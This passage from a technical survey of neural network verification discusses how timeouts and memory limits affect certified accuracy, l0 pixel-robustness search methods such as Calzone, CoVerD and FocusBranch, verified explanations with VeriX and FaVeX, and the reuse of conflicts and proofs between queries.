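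For radius 2/255, the narrow CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 66.04% and the wide one 60.28%. If all the timeouts were robust images, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wide network would be ahead. The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs of networks, so these experiments don't establish which network is more robust in any of the three pairs.

Excluding timeouts from the calculation would give 70.7% and 70.4% for the same two networks, but this assumes that undecided images are robust as often as decided ones. They may well be robust more often, because the verifier has already searched for a counterexample to each one without finding any. Stopping runs early lowers the certified accuracy slightly further each time a run is stopped by mistake. Researchers can avoid the bias by reporting the share of timeouts next to the certified accuracy, as in Kaulen's table,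 so that readers can work out both ends of the range.

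## How verification runs out of memory

A verifier can also fail by running out of memory. Published results often count these failures together with timeouts, but a longer time limit doesn't prevent them, and they can happen within seconds after the verifier starts.

When a verifier runs out of memory on a CPU, the operating system may kill the process, sometimes before the verifier can print a message. On a GPU, requesting more memory than is free causes an error, and the program crashes unless it catches the error and retries with fewer subproblems at a time. If it retries, the user sees only a slower run, which may later time out. Some tools stop and return "unknown", the same result they give when a bound is too loose.

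### Star sets and ImageStars

The exact mode of NNV stores the sets of values that it follows through the network as star sets. A star set has a centre c, m generators v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on m coefficients t₁ to tₘ. It contains every point

c + t₁v₁ + … + tₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, extended the idea to images. In an ImageStar, the centre and the generators are themselves images, with one number for every pixel and channel.

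For a 4×4 greyscale image in which one pixel may change by up to 2, the centre is the original image, and the only generator is an image with a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere. The generator's coefficient t₁ is constrained by −2 ≤ t₁ ≤ 2. Each additional pixel that may change independently needs its own generator and coefficient, so a box with k perturbed features needs k generators. If all pixels brighten by the same amount, one generator is enough.

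Convolutions and other linear layers are easy for NNV to handle exactly. It applies the layer to the centre, applies it without the biases to each generator, and leaves the constraints unchanged. Each generator then has as many entries as the layer has outputs, which can be far more than the image has. The first layer of VGG16 and the larger VGG19 outputs 224 × 224 × 64 values, or about 3.2 million, and each takes eight bytes in double precision.

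| Generators | Memory for this layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7 MB |
| 100 | 2.6 GB |
| 150,528 (every input value perturbed) | 3.9 TB |

Tran and colleagues put the memory for 100 generators at about 2.4 GB, which matches the table if they count in binary gigabytes (2³⁰ bytes). Their generators come from relaxed ReLUs instead of perturbed pixels, but both kinds take up the same amount of memory.

Most of the 3.9 TB would be zeros, because each input value affects at most 576 neurons in the first layer. Storing only the nonzero entries would take about 0.7 GB, plus a record of their positions. The saving shrinks in deeper layers, where each input value affects a larger share of the neurons.

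### How splitting multiplies the sets

If a neuron's input is −1 + t, with t between −2 and 2, the exact method splits the star set at t = 1. Where t ≥ 1, the ReLU changes nothing. Where t ≤ 1, it outputs zero, so the method sets that neuron's entry to zero in the centre and in every generator. Each part needs its own copy of the centre and generators.

The next unstable neuron can split both parts again, so a layer with N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ sets. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, can produce even more. In a two-by-two block, any of the four values may be the largest, so a pooling layer with N outputs can produce up to 4ᴺ sets.

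NNV's approximate mode keeps a single set. For each unstable neuron, it adds one generator and three constraints, which describe the triangle relaxation. The next table compares the two modes for 100 unstable neurons in the first layer of VGG19. The exact column uses the earlier formula for the maximum number of regions and assumes the verifier keeps all the sets in memory at once.

| Perturbed features | Sets in exact mode, at most | Memory, exact | Memory, approximate |
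|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 5.2 GB | 2.6 GB |
| 2 | 5,051 | 389 GB | 2.6 GB |
| 3 | 166,751 | 17 TB | 2.7 GB |

A verifier can avoid most of this memory use by following one set all the way to the output before starting the next. It then stores only a few sets at a time, but it still has to process all of them, so running time becomes the limit instead of memory.

Tran and colleagues measured how quickly the exact mode slows down as the perturbation set grows, even with a single generator. Their set was a short segment of the line between a photograph of a bell pepper and an altered version that the network misclassifies. Many pixels change along this segment, but they all depend on one coefficient. In the slowest case, exact analysis of VGG19 took 234 seconds, and doubling the segment's length raised this to 1,770 seconds. The approximate mode took 72 and 197 seconds for the same two lengths.

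Approximate methods can run out of memory too. On a machine with 63 GB, Tran and colleagues tested their own implementation of DeepPoly on a digit classifier, perturbing only the brightest pixels. It finished when an average of 21 pixels could change but ran out of memory with 25. With 15 pixels, it finished at the original interval width but ran out of memory when each pixel could vary over an interval 50% wider. The approximate ImageStar method finished in all of these cases, so the failures may have had more to do with the implementation than with DeepPoly itself. Tran and colleagues conclude that every method they know of, including their own, can handle large networks only when the input set is small.

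### What a GPU has to hold

CROWN doesn't need a generator for every perturbed feature, because it works backwards from the output. A linear bound on one margin has one coefficient per input, so for VGG16 it takes up 150,528 numbers, or 0.6 MB in single precision. This helps explain how α,β-CROWN could prove properties of VGG16 with every input value perturbed. However, the verifier also needs limits for the hidden neurons, and GPUs usually have less memory than the computers they are in. The experiments that Vorobyov and Ilyushin published in June 2026 used cards with 48 GB each. Three kinds of data take up most of the space:

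- **Weights.** A layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons has about a billion weights, which take up 4.3 GB.
- **Coefficient matrices.** To bound all h neurons of a layer at once, CROWN needs one row of coefficients for each. If the layer it has reached on its way back also has h neurons, the matrix has h² entries.
- **Slopes.** α-CROWN stores its tuned slopes for the unstable neurons. It can use a different slope for each quantity it bounds, and in a search it needs a separate set for every subproblem.

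Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing this data among GPUs, both borrowed from the training of large models. Tensor parallelism splits every weight matrix and coefficient matrix, and each GPU computes with its own part. Weight sharding splits only the weight matrices, and each GPU collects the missing parts of a layer's matrix just before processing that layer and deletes them afterwards.

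For a network with d layers of h neurons each, they estimate peak memory as follows, where P is the number of GPUs and C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once.

| Method | Numbers stored on each GPU |
|---|---|
| One GPU | (d + C) · h² |
| Tensor parallelism | (d + C) · h²/P |
| Weight sharding | (d/P + 1 + C) · h² |

The extra 1 in the last row accounts for the full weight matrix of the current layer. Adding GPUs shrinks only the d/P term, so memory with sharding cannot fall below (1 + C) · h².

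### Dividing the network between two GPUs

Tensor parallelism reduced memory use by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts. On a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, using two GPUs reduced peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU.

In deeper networks, this saving made the bounds looser. Computing accurate limits for the hidden neurons would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic instead. With two layers of 256 neurons, the bounds agreed with those from one GPU to seven decimal places. With four layers they differed by between 2.5 and 5.6, and with six layers by as much as 792. The bounds were still valid, but a bound that is 792 too low is very unlikely to prove anything without a huge number of splits.

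Weight sharding left the bounds bit-for-bit identical because each GPU performs the same arithmetic as before. It reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with four or eight layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, but the reduction was negligible on networks with 1,024 or fewer neurons per layer.

The formula predicts actual memory use poorly. For four layers and two GPUs, it predicts that sharding saves between 12% and 20%, depending on C, but the measured saving was 34%. With 8,192 neurons per layer and four coefficient matrices, it predicts about 2.1 GB on one GPU, but the measured peak was 14.8 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the gap mainly to extra buffers and to memory that the software reserves but cannot use efficiently.

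### Slopes and batch size

All of these savings came from computing one set of bounds, without branch and bound. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of a full search with β-CROWN on a digit classifier with only 1.5 MB of weights, sharding the weights saved no memory. In this search, the GPU bounds subproblems together in groups called batches.

| Batch size | Subproblems in ten rounds | Peak on one GPU | Peak per GPU with sharding |
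|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 212 MB | 216 MB |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |

Slopes take up nearly all of the 1.5 GB in the second row. Sharding even added 4 MB because the GPUs need space to exchange weights.

The difference between the rows is about 0.37 MB per subproblem, a quarter the size of the whole network. At that rate, a 48 GB card could hold about 130,000 subproblems at once. The verifier must also keep a list of the subproblems it hasn't bounded yet. Storing all the slopes for a million of these would take 370 GB, so the verifier may have to discard some slopes or move them to slower memory.

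A smaller batch saves memory but needs more rounds. At the rates in the table, 49,888 subproblems take ten rounds with the larger batch and about 80 with the smaller one. Each small round is probably shorter, but GPUs are efficient only when they have enough work to run in parallel. If the batch has to be very small, the GPU loses much of its advantage over an ordinary processor, and a query that would have run out of memory times out instead.

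Reducing the batch doesn't always help. A larger image classifier, with 95 MB of weights, needed more than 4 GB for slopes before the search made its first split. The verifier can tune fewer slopes, which loosens the bounds, or divide them among GPUs, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose as the next step. A small vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights reached a peak of 1 GB while processing 78 subproblems, so the size of the network file is a poor guide to the memory needed.

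Batch size can also distort comparisons between tools. Sharding appeared to have a 27-fold advantage in early runs only because the single-GPU version enlarged its batches automatically and the sharded version didn't. The advantage disappeared when Vorobyov and Ilyushin made both versions process the same number of subproblems per round.

### Less memory, same timeout

Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, can use far less memory and still run out of time. An early version saved the entire table of simplex equations at every split so that it could return to it later. Version 2.0 instead adds a variable a = h − z for each ReLU, where z is the input and h the output. Since a can never be negative, requiring a ≤ 0 makes h equal z, which turns the ReLU on. Requiring h ≤ 0 turns it off. Splits therefore change only the bounds on variables, and Marabou can undo them without a copy of the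 equations.

In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) compared the two versions on 745 queries, giving each query one processor core, one hour and 8 GB of memory. The median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. The table shows five queries about activation patterns in the ACAS Xu networks.

| Query | Early version | Memory | Version 2.0 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 10 | timeout | 1,170 MB | timeout | 57 MB |
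| Pattern 12 | timeout | 1,035 MB | timeout | 56 MB |
| Pattern 1 | timeout | 1,002 MB | counterexample, 3 s | 43 MB |
| Pattern 112 | counterexample, 161 s | 678 MB | counterexample, 3,147 s | 64 MB |
| Pattern 120 | counterexample, 3,323 s | 1,127 MB | timeout | 59 MB |

On many queries in this group, as in the first two rows, memory use fell by about 95% but the search still hit the one-hour limit. Neither version came close to 8 GB on these queries, so more memory would not have helped. Version 2.0 was much faster on most of the 745 queries, but it also had a new search procedure and better bounds, so the lower memory use explains only part of the speedup. The memory saving is still useful for large sets of queries, because a computer with 8 GB free can run about seven at once if each needs 1.1 GB, and more than 100 if each needs 60 MB, provided it has enough processor cores.

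### Verifying the program instead of the network

Memory runs out much sooner for software verifiers, which check the network's actual program code, including its floating-point rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on 912 short C programs with known correct answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. Each run had four processor cores, 15 GB of memory and 900 seconds of processor time.

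| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Timeout | Out of memory | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 80 | 340 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 539 | 211 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 243 | 292 | 180 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 482 | 58 | 313 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 292 | 265 | 318 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 754 | 1 | 109 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 894 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 390 | 152 | 361 |

About 15% of all runs ran out of memory, and 37% were reported as timeouts. The true share of timeouts is higher, because CBMC returns an error code when it times out. Other errors and "unknown" results came from mathematical functions that the tools don't support. A user who sees only "error" may therefore not know whether to buy more memory, allow more time or choose another tool.

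The networks were very small by the standards of the verification competition. On average, the tools correctly answered 42% of the single-layer programs, which had at most ten values each. For programs containing whole networks, the average was below 10% in every group.

ESBMC was the most successful tool that gave no wrong answers. On networks that encode logical formulas, its memory use first rose with network size, then fell almost to zero above about 6,000 parameters. ESBMC first steps through the program and builds a formula that describes every operation, then passes the formula to an SMT solver, which typically needs more memory. Manino and colleagues think that ESBMC probably ran out of time on the largest networks before it reached the solver. Low memory use in a run that timed out therefore doesn't show that the query would fit in memory given more time.

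## Queries over many possible sets of features, from 2022

An attacker may be able to change any three pixels of an image, and nobody knows in advance which three. A doctor may want to know which measurements a diagnosis depends on, and the answer could be any subset of them. In both cases the verifier has to account for many possible sets of features, which multiplies the computation needed for each query.

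### Robustness to changes in any t pixels

A classifier is robust to t-pixel changes at an image if its answer stays the same whichever t pixels change and whatever values they take. Researchers call this l0 robustness, after a measure that counts the nonzero entries in a list. Each chosen pixel may take any value from black to white, so its interval is as wide as possible.

A digit image with 784 pixels contains 306,936 pairs of pixels, 80,007,984 triples and about 15.6 billion sets of four. For one image, a verifier that checked a thousand sets per second would take 22 hours to check the triples and six months to check the sets of four.

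A MILP solver can handle the choice of pixels within one query, for example by giving each pixel a binary variable and requiring that at most t of them equal 1. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) tried a MILP encoding of the problem on image classifiers in *FOCUSBRANCH*, letting three to six pixels change. The solver completed 1,245 proofs for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, but none for convolutional networks.

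### Covering small sets with larger ones

A proof that covers 50 pixels perturbed together also covers all 19,600 triples among them. A covering design is a collection of large sets in which every possible small set is contained in at least one large set. With seven pixels, for example, the sets 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356 contain all 21 pairs, so seven proofs about three pixels can replace 21 proofs about two.

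For the triples in a digit image, the saving can be enormous:

| Pixels per set | Triples in each set | Sets needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 80,007,984 |
| 10 | 120 | 666,734 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 70,183 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 4,083 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 495 |

The last column is the total number of triples divided by the number in each set. Real designs need more sets because some triples appear in several sets.

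But the property is harder to prove for larger sets, because they make more neurons unstable. Changing all 50 pixels together may also change the answer even though no three of them can, so a failed proof for a large set leaves the original question open.

Calzone, which Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, uses sampling to choose the sizes:

1. Test random sets of various sizes to estimate how often a proof succeeds and how long it takes.
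2. From these estimates, calculate which sequence of sizes should take the least time in total.
3. Cover the image with sets of the first size, and try to prove each one with fast incomplete bounds.
4. Cover each set that fails with smaller sets, and repeat.
5. If a set of only t pixels still fails, give it to a MILP solver.

Starting with large sets can reduce the number of queries even if most of the proofs fail. Covering every triple in a 50-pixel set takes at least 18 sets of 20 pixels. If all designs had their minimum size and all queries took equally long, starting with sets of 50 would take fewer queries than starting with sets of 20 as long as fewer than about 90% of the proofs for the larger sets failed.

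CoVerD, a 2024 successor from the same group, allows sets of different sizes within one design. It uses formulas to predict the average and spread of the set sizes, so it can compare candidate designs without building them. It then generates the chosen design's sets only as needed.

A 2026 version of CoVerD checks an easier property of each set, namely whether the network's answer can change when at most t of the set's pixels change. Suppose that bound propagation gives a linear bound on the margin, and that each of 50 pixels can lower this bound by up to 0.02. Changing all 50 can lower the bound by up to 1, but changing only three can lower it by at most 0.06. The tool computes this maximum drop by adding the t largest effects, without listing the combinations of pixels.

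### How FocusBranch searches

In all of these designs, one set must contain all t changed pixels. FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues presented in 2026, can also fix only some of the changed pixels. Each subproblem has a focus set S and a level l, and at most t − l of the changed pixels may lie outside S. With t = 4, S = {1, 3} and l = 2, one proof covers all 305,371 sets of four that contain both pixel 1 and pixel 3.

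To bound a subproblem, FocusBranch adds the l largest effects within S to the t − l largest effects among all remaining pixels. Suppose the linear bound is 1.0 at the original image, pixels 1 and 3 can each lower it by 0.1, and four other pixels can each lower it by 0.3. If any four pixels may change, the bound falls to −0.2 and proves nothing. If pixels 1 and 3 must be among the four, it falls only to 0.2, which proves the subproblem.

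When a bound fails and S has more than l pixels, FocusBranch covers S with smaller sets, as Calzone does. If S has exactly l pixels, the tool instead raises l by one and creates a subproblem for each pixel it could add to S. It can skip many of these subproblems. For example, {1, 3, 7} needs no check if the tool has already proved {1, 3}, {1, 7} or {3, 7}. Sets of t pixels that still fail go to a MILP solver, so the method is exact if that solver is exact and has enough time.

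Before the search, FocusBranch samples subproblems at every level and picks the starting level with the shortest predicted running time. On one fully connected digit classifier with t = 5, it proved 61 of 70 images using both ways of splitting, 56 when it could only cover sets with smaller ones, and 49 when it could only add pixels.

### Results for three to six pixels

Deng and colleagues tested 13 classifiers of digits, clothing and colour photographs on a server with four large GPUs. They allowed 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network, and excluded images with known counterexamples. The table compares FocusBranch with the 2026 version of CoVerD, the strongest earlier tool.

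| t | Sets of t pixels in a digit image | Images tested, over all networks | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 316 trillion | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The two tools perform almost equally at t = 3, but at t = 6 FocusBranch verifies nearly three times as many images as the other tool. Its success rate still drops from 99.8% at t = 3 to 57% at t = 6. Only 7% of its proofs used the MILP solver, so most of the work is computing bounds for huge numbers of subproblems.

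Part of FocusBranch's improvement over CoVerD comes from better use of the hardware, since FocusBranch bounds subproblems in batches and CoVerD doesn't. Deng and colleagues reran both tools on one GPU without parallel processing, mostly at t = 5 and 6. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still proved 292 images, compared with 197 for CoVerD, and was 5.5 times as fast on the images that both proved. On convolutional networks, it proved 140 images, compared with 155 for CoVerD, at about the same speed.

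The new search doesn't help convolutional networks because each of their early neurons depends on only a small patch of pixels. If even one changed pixel may lie anywhere, it could be the pixel that affects any given neuron most. The bounds stay loose until the focus set has to contain every changed pixel, and then FocusBranch works just like CoVerD.

Deng and colleagues tested their largest network, which had 34,688 neurons, only at t = 3. FocusBranch proved eight of nine images in an average of 13 minutes each. At t = 6, the largest networks had about 4,500 neurons, and FocusBranch proved only four of 47 images for one of them, a clothing classifier. VGG16 is much larger, but the competition's queries about it used narrow intervals and fixed sets of features.

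Deng and colleagues acknowledge that FocusBranch can be slow to find counterexamples, because it processes all subproblems at one level before going deeper, and that it repeats work when sets overlap. They also acknowledge that small variations in timing can change its plan, which affects images close to the time limit. In two runs of the single-GPU test with identical settings, FocusBranch proved 15 and then 18 images for one network, while CoVerD proved 18 and then 12. A later version of FocusBranch smooths the estimates and chose the same plan in all repeated tests.

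### Finding the features that matter

A verified explanation is a set of features that, if held fixed, guarantees the classifier's answer stays the same when all the other features change by up to ε, in any combination. The most useful explanations are small, but a digit image has 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets of pixels, far too many to try.

VeriX, which Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett published in 2023, needs only one query per feature. It goes through the features in order and uses the verifier to check whether the network's answer can change when the next feature and all those already freed vary together. If the verifier proves that it can't, the feature is freed too. Otherwise the feature stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation.

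With an exact verifier and no time limit, VeriX returns an explanation that contains no unnecessary features. A counterexample found with some features free is still a counterexample when more are free, so a feature that couldn't be freed when it was tested still can't be freed at the end. But testing the features in a different order might give a smaller explanation, so VeriX doesn't necessarily find the smallest one.

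This approach avoids the exponential number of subsets, but the individual queries become harder. Each freed feature stays free in every later query, so k can reach the hundreds. VeriX+, a later version, tests whole groups of features at once. If a group fails, VeriX+ splits it in half and tests each half.

### What a timeout does to an explanation

VeriX fixes a feature whenever a proof fails, including when the verifier times out. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban show the effect on the nine-input breast cancer classifier described at the start, with ε = 0.6. The verifier first frees features 1 to 5. The table shows the rest of the run under the standard method and under the alternative used in their tool, FaVeX, which keeps a feature free after a timeout.

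| Feature tested | Free features, standard method | Result | Free features, FaVeX | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1–6 | counterexample | 1–6 | counterexample |
| 7 | 1–5, 7 | timeout | 1–5, 7 | timeout |
| 8 | 1–5, 8 | proved | 1–5, 7, 8 | counterexample |
| 9 | 1–5, 8, 9 | timeout | 1–5, 7, 9 | counterexample |

The standard explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9. Only feature 6 has a counterexample justifying its inclusion, and a faster verifier might have removed either 7 or 9. The user can't tell from the explanation alone which features have a counterexample.

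FaVeX instead reports features 1 to 5 as proved, features 6, 8 and 9 as refuted, and feature 7 as unknown. The explanation consists of the refuted and unknown features, so it has four features instead of three, but the user can see why each one is there. If the verifier always gives an answer, no feature is unknown and the two definitions match.

However, a refuted feature may be harmless when the unknown features are fixed, because it was refuted with both the free and the unknown features allowed to change. The counterexample for feature 8 needs feature 7 to change too, and the standard run proved that feature 8 can change safely along with features 1 to 5. An explanation that fixes features 6, 7 and 9 therefore does not need to fix feature 8.

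Keeping unknown features free saves time and helps find counterexamples on large networks. De Palma and colleagues tested three digit images on a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, with ε = 0.25 and a limit of 60 seconds per query. The standard explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average and took four hours each, and no counterexamples were found. With the three groups, the explanations contained 457 pixels, of which 207 were refuted and 249 unknown, and took 74 minutes.

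The likely reason is that the standard method fixes every feature it can't settle, so the set of free features stops growing at a size where neither proofs nor counterexamples are easy to find. If the unsettled features are left free, the set keeps growing until counterexamples become easy to find. An explanation that covers more than half the image is still not very informative, and even the refuted pixels make up about a quarter of it.

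### How FaVeX saves time

FaVeX starts by testing groups of features, as VeriX+ does, and gives each group a tenth of the usual time limit. Once a group has shrunk to a single feature and that feature fails, FaVeX tests the remaining features one by one, because by then most large groups would fail.

FaVeX also searches for counterexamples in a smaller space. The previous search ended at an input close to a misclassification. FaVeX keeps the earlier features at their values in that input and varies only the newly added ones, searching from 128 starting points in parallel. If it finds a counterexample, it does not need branch and bound.

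The next table gives the average time per explanation for digit classifiers. De Palma and colleagues used the same verifier for all three methods. The first two rows are for standard explanations, and the last two are for explanations with three groups.

| ReLUs | ε | One feature at a time (VeriX) | Groups (VeriX+) | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 100 | 0.2 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
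| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 1,165 s | 1,027 s | 613 s |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 4,447 s |

Testing groups was slower than testing single features on the largest network, because so many pixels ended up in the explanation that most groups failed. FaVeX was the fastest in every comparison, but its advantage over the simplest method shrank from nearly ninefold to less than twofold. On colour photographs, FaVeX took almost two hours per image with the largest network, only 5% less than testing one feature at a time.

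FaVeX can also save the splits from one query and start the next query with them. This is sound for any later query on the same network because the splits divide the problem into cases that together cover everything, and the verifier computes new bounds for each case. On traffic signs with a 100-ReLU network, reusing splits reduced the time from 477 seconds to 275. Adding the smaller search space reduced it to 55 seconds, and switching to single features reduced it to 30. On the two convolutional networks, reusing splits made almost no difference, probably because splits that help one query rarely help the next when there are so many neurons to split on.

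### When learned conflicts carry over

A verifier can reuse conclusions as well as splits from earlier queries, but this is not always sound. Conflict clauses record combinations of ReLU states that can't lead to a counterexample. Verifiers used to discard these clauses at the end of each query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) keeps them for later queries and uses a SAT solver to check each new branch against them.

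Reusing conflicts from an old query in a new one is provably sound if both queries concern the same network and the new query's perturbation set and set of forbidden outputs each lie inside the old query's. Any counterexample to the new query would then also be a counterexample to the old one, with the same activation pattern, so the old conflict would already have excluded it.

Reusing a result from a smaller box on a larger one can produce false proofs. In the small network worked through by hand at the start, the first ReLU can't be off if both inputs lie in [−0.4, 0.4]. A verifier that reused this result after widening the box to [−1, 1] would skip inputs that turn the ReLU off, including any counterexamples among them.

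Elsaleh and colleagues tested the idea in Marabou on three tasks. The first was to find the largest ε at which a digit classifier is robust, by testing values and narrowing the range each time. Conflicts from a larger ε are valid for every smaller one, and reusing them cut the average time from 316 seconds to 234 and raised the number of solved images from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

The second task used input splitting. Each part lies inside the box it came from, so conflicts found for a query always apply to its parts. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84 seconds to 44, a 1.92x speedup.

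Reusing conflicts helped very little in the third task, finding explanations. After a proof, the search frees more features, so the next perturbation set isn't contained in the previous one and the conflicts don't carry over. They carry over only after a counterexample or a timeout, when the search fixes some features again. Of 1,000 traffic signs, only 70 produced any conflicts that later queries could use. For these 70, the average explanation found within the time limit shrank from 849 features to 844.

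The verifier also used few of the conflicts it stored. In the search for the largest ε, it recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image, but they closed a branch or fixed a neuron only about eight times. Elsaleh and colleagues didn't remove unnecessary neurons from the conflicts, and a long conflict applies only in branches that match nearly all of it. Shortening the conflicts, as BICCOS does with its cuts, might make them more useful, though it would take extra time.

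### Sharing proofs between queries

Proof sharing works even when the perturbation sets don't overlap. Marc Fischer and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for fast incomplete verifiers. It starts with a template, which is a box of neuron values at a middle layer, and a proof that every point in the template leads to the correct class. Verification of a new query can then stop at that layer if the query's own box lies inside the template. For example, if the template allows [0, 3] for one neuron and [0, 2] for another, a query with limits of [0.5, 2] and [0, 1.8] can stop there. If the first neuron's limits were [0.5, 3.2] instead, the query would have to continue through the remaining layers, because 3.2 is outside the template.

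This is sound as long as the later layers and the property are the same. CoVeNN uses the same kind of check to join the parts of a network, but here one box serves many queries. To build a template, the verifier takes the box from a successful query and widens it as long as the proof still works. Fischer and colleagues made verification up to 2.9 times as fast.

Whether this saves time depends mainly on how many queries fit inside a template. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speedup. If a network has L equally slow layers, a share ρ of the queries match a template at layer j, and building and checking templates adds a fraction c to the running time, then the speedup is

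1/(1 + c − ρ(L − j)/L)

With seven layers, templates at layer 2 and c = 0.1, a match rate of 80% gives a speedup of about 1.9. If no queries match, verification takes 10% longer. The method saves time only if more than 14% of queries match.

A template that covers several queries must treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of them. If ten queries each have five unstable neurons, with no overlap, the template has 50, and its bounds may be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore measured how many neurons stay stable across most queries about an image. When this number was low, there were usually few matches, especially in the first layer, but a high number didn't guarantee matches because the neurons' limits can still differ between queries.

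They then tested proof sharing on queries from Calzone and CoVerD with t = 3, using 750,000 queries per network. One method always put a single template at each of layers 2 and 3, as earlier work had done. Their own tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample queries per image, then chooses the layers and the number of templates. It uses no templates if the formula predicts no gain. The table shows four of the networks, with speeds relative to verification without templates.

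| Network | Matches, fixed layers | Speed | Matches, FastCert | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained for certification | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| Digits, trained on adversarial examples | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| Photographs, trained for certification | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 0% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.99 |

With fixed layers, proof sharing made some runs up to 14% slower. FastCert avoided most of these losses and was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed method on average. Photograph classifiers with ordinary training worked best without templates. The experiments left out the MILP step for sets that the bounds can't prove, so they don't measure how much time sharing would save in a complete exact search.

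Even if every query matched a template at layer 2 of a seven-layer network, sharing would make verification at most 3.5 times as fast. Allowing any five pixels to change instead of any four, however, multiplies the number of possible pixel sets in a digit image by 156.
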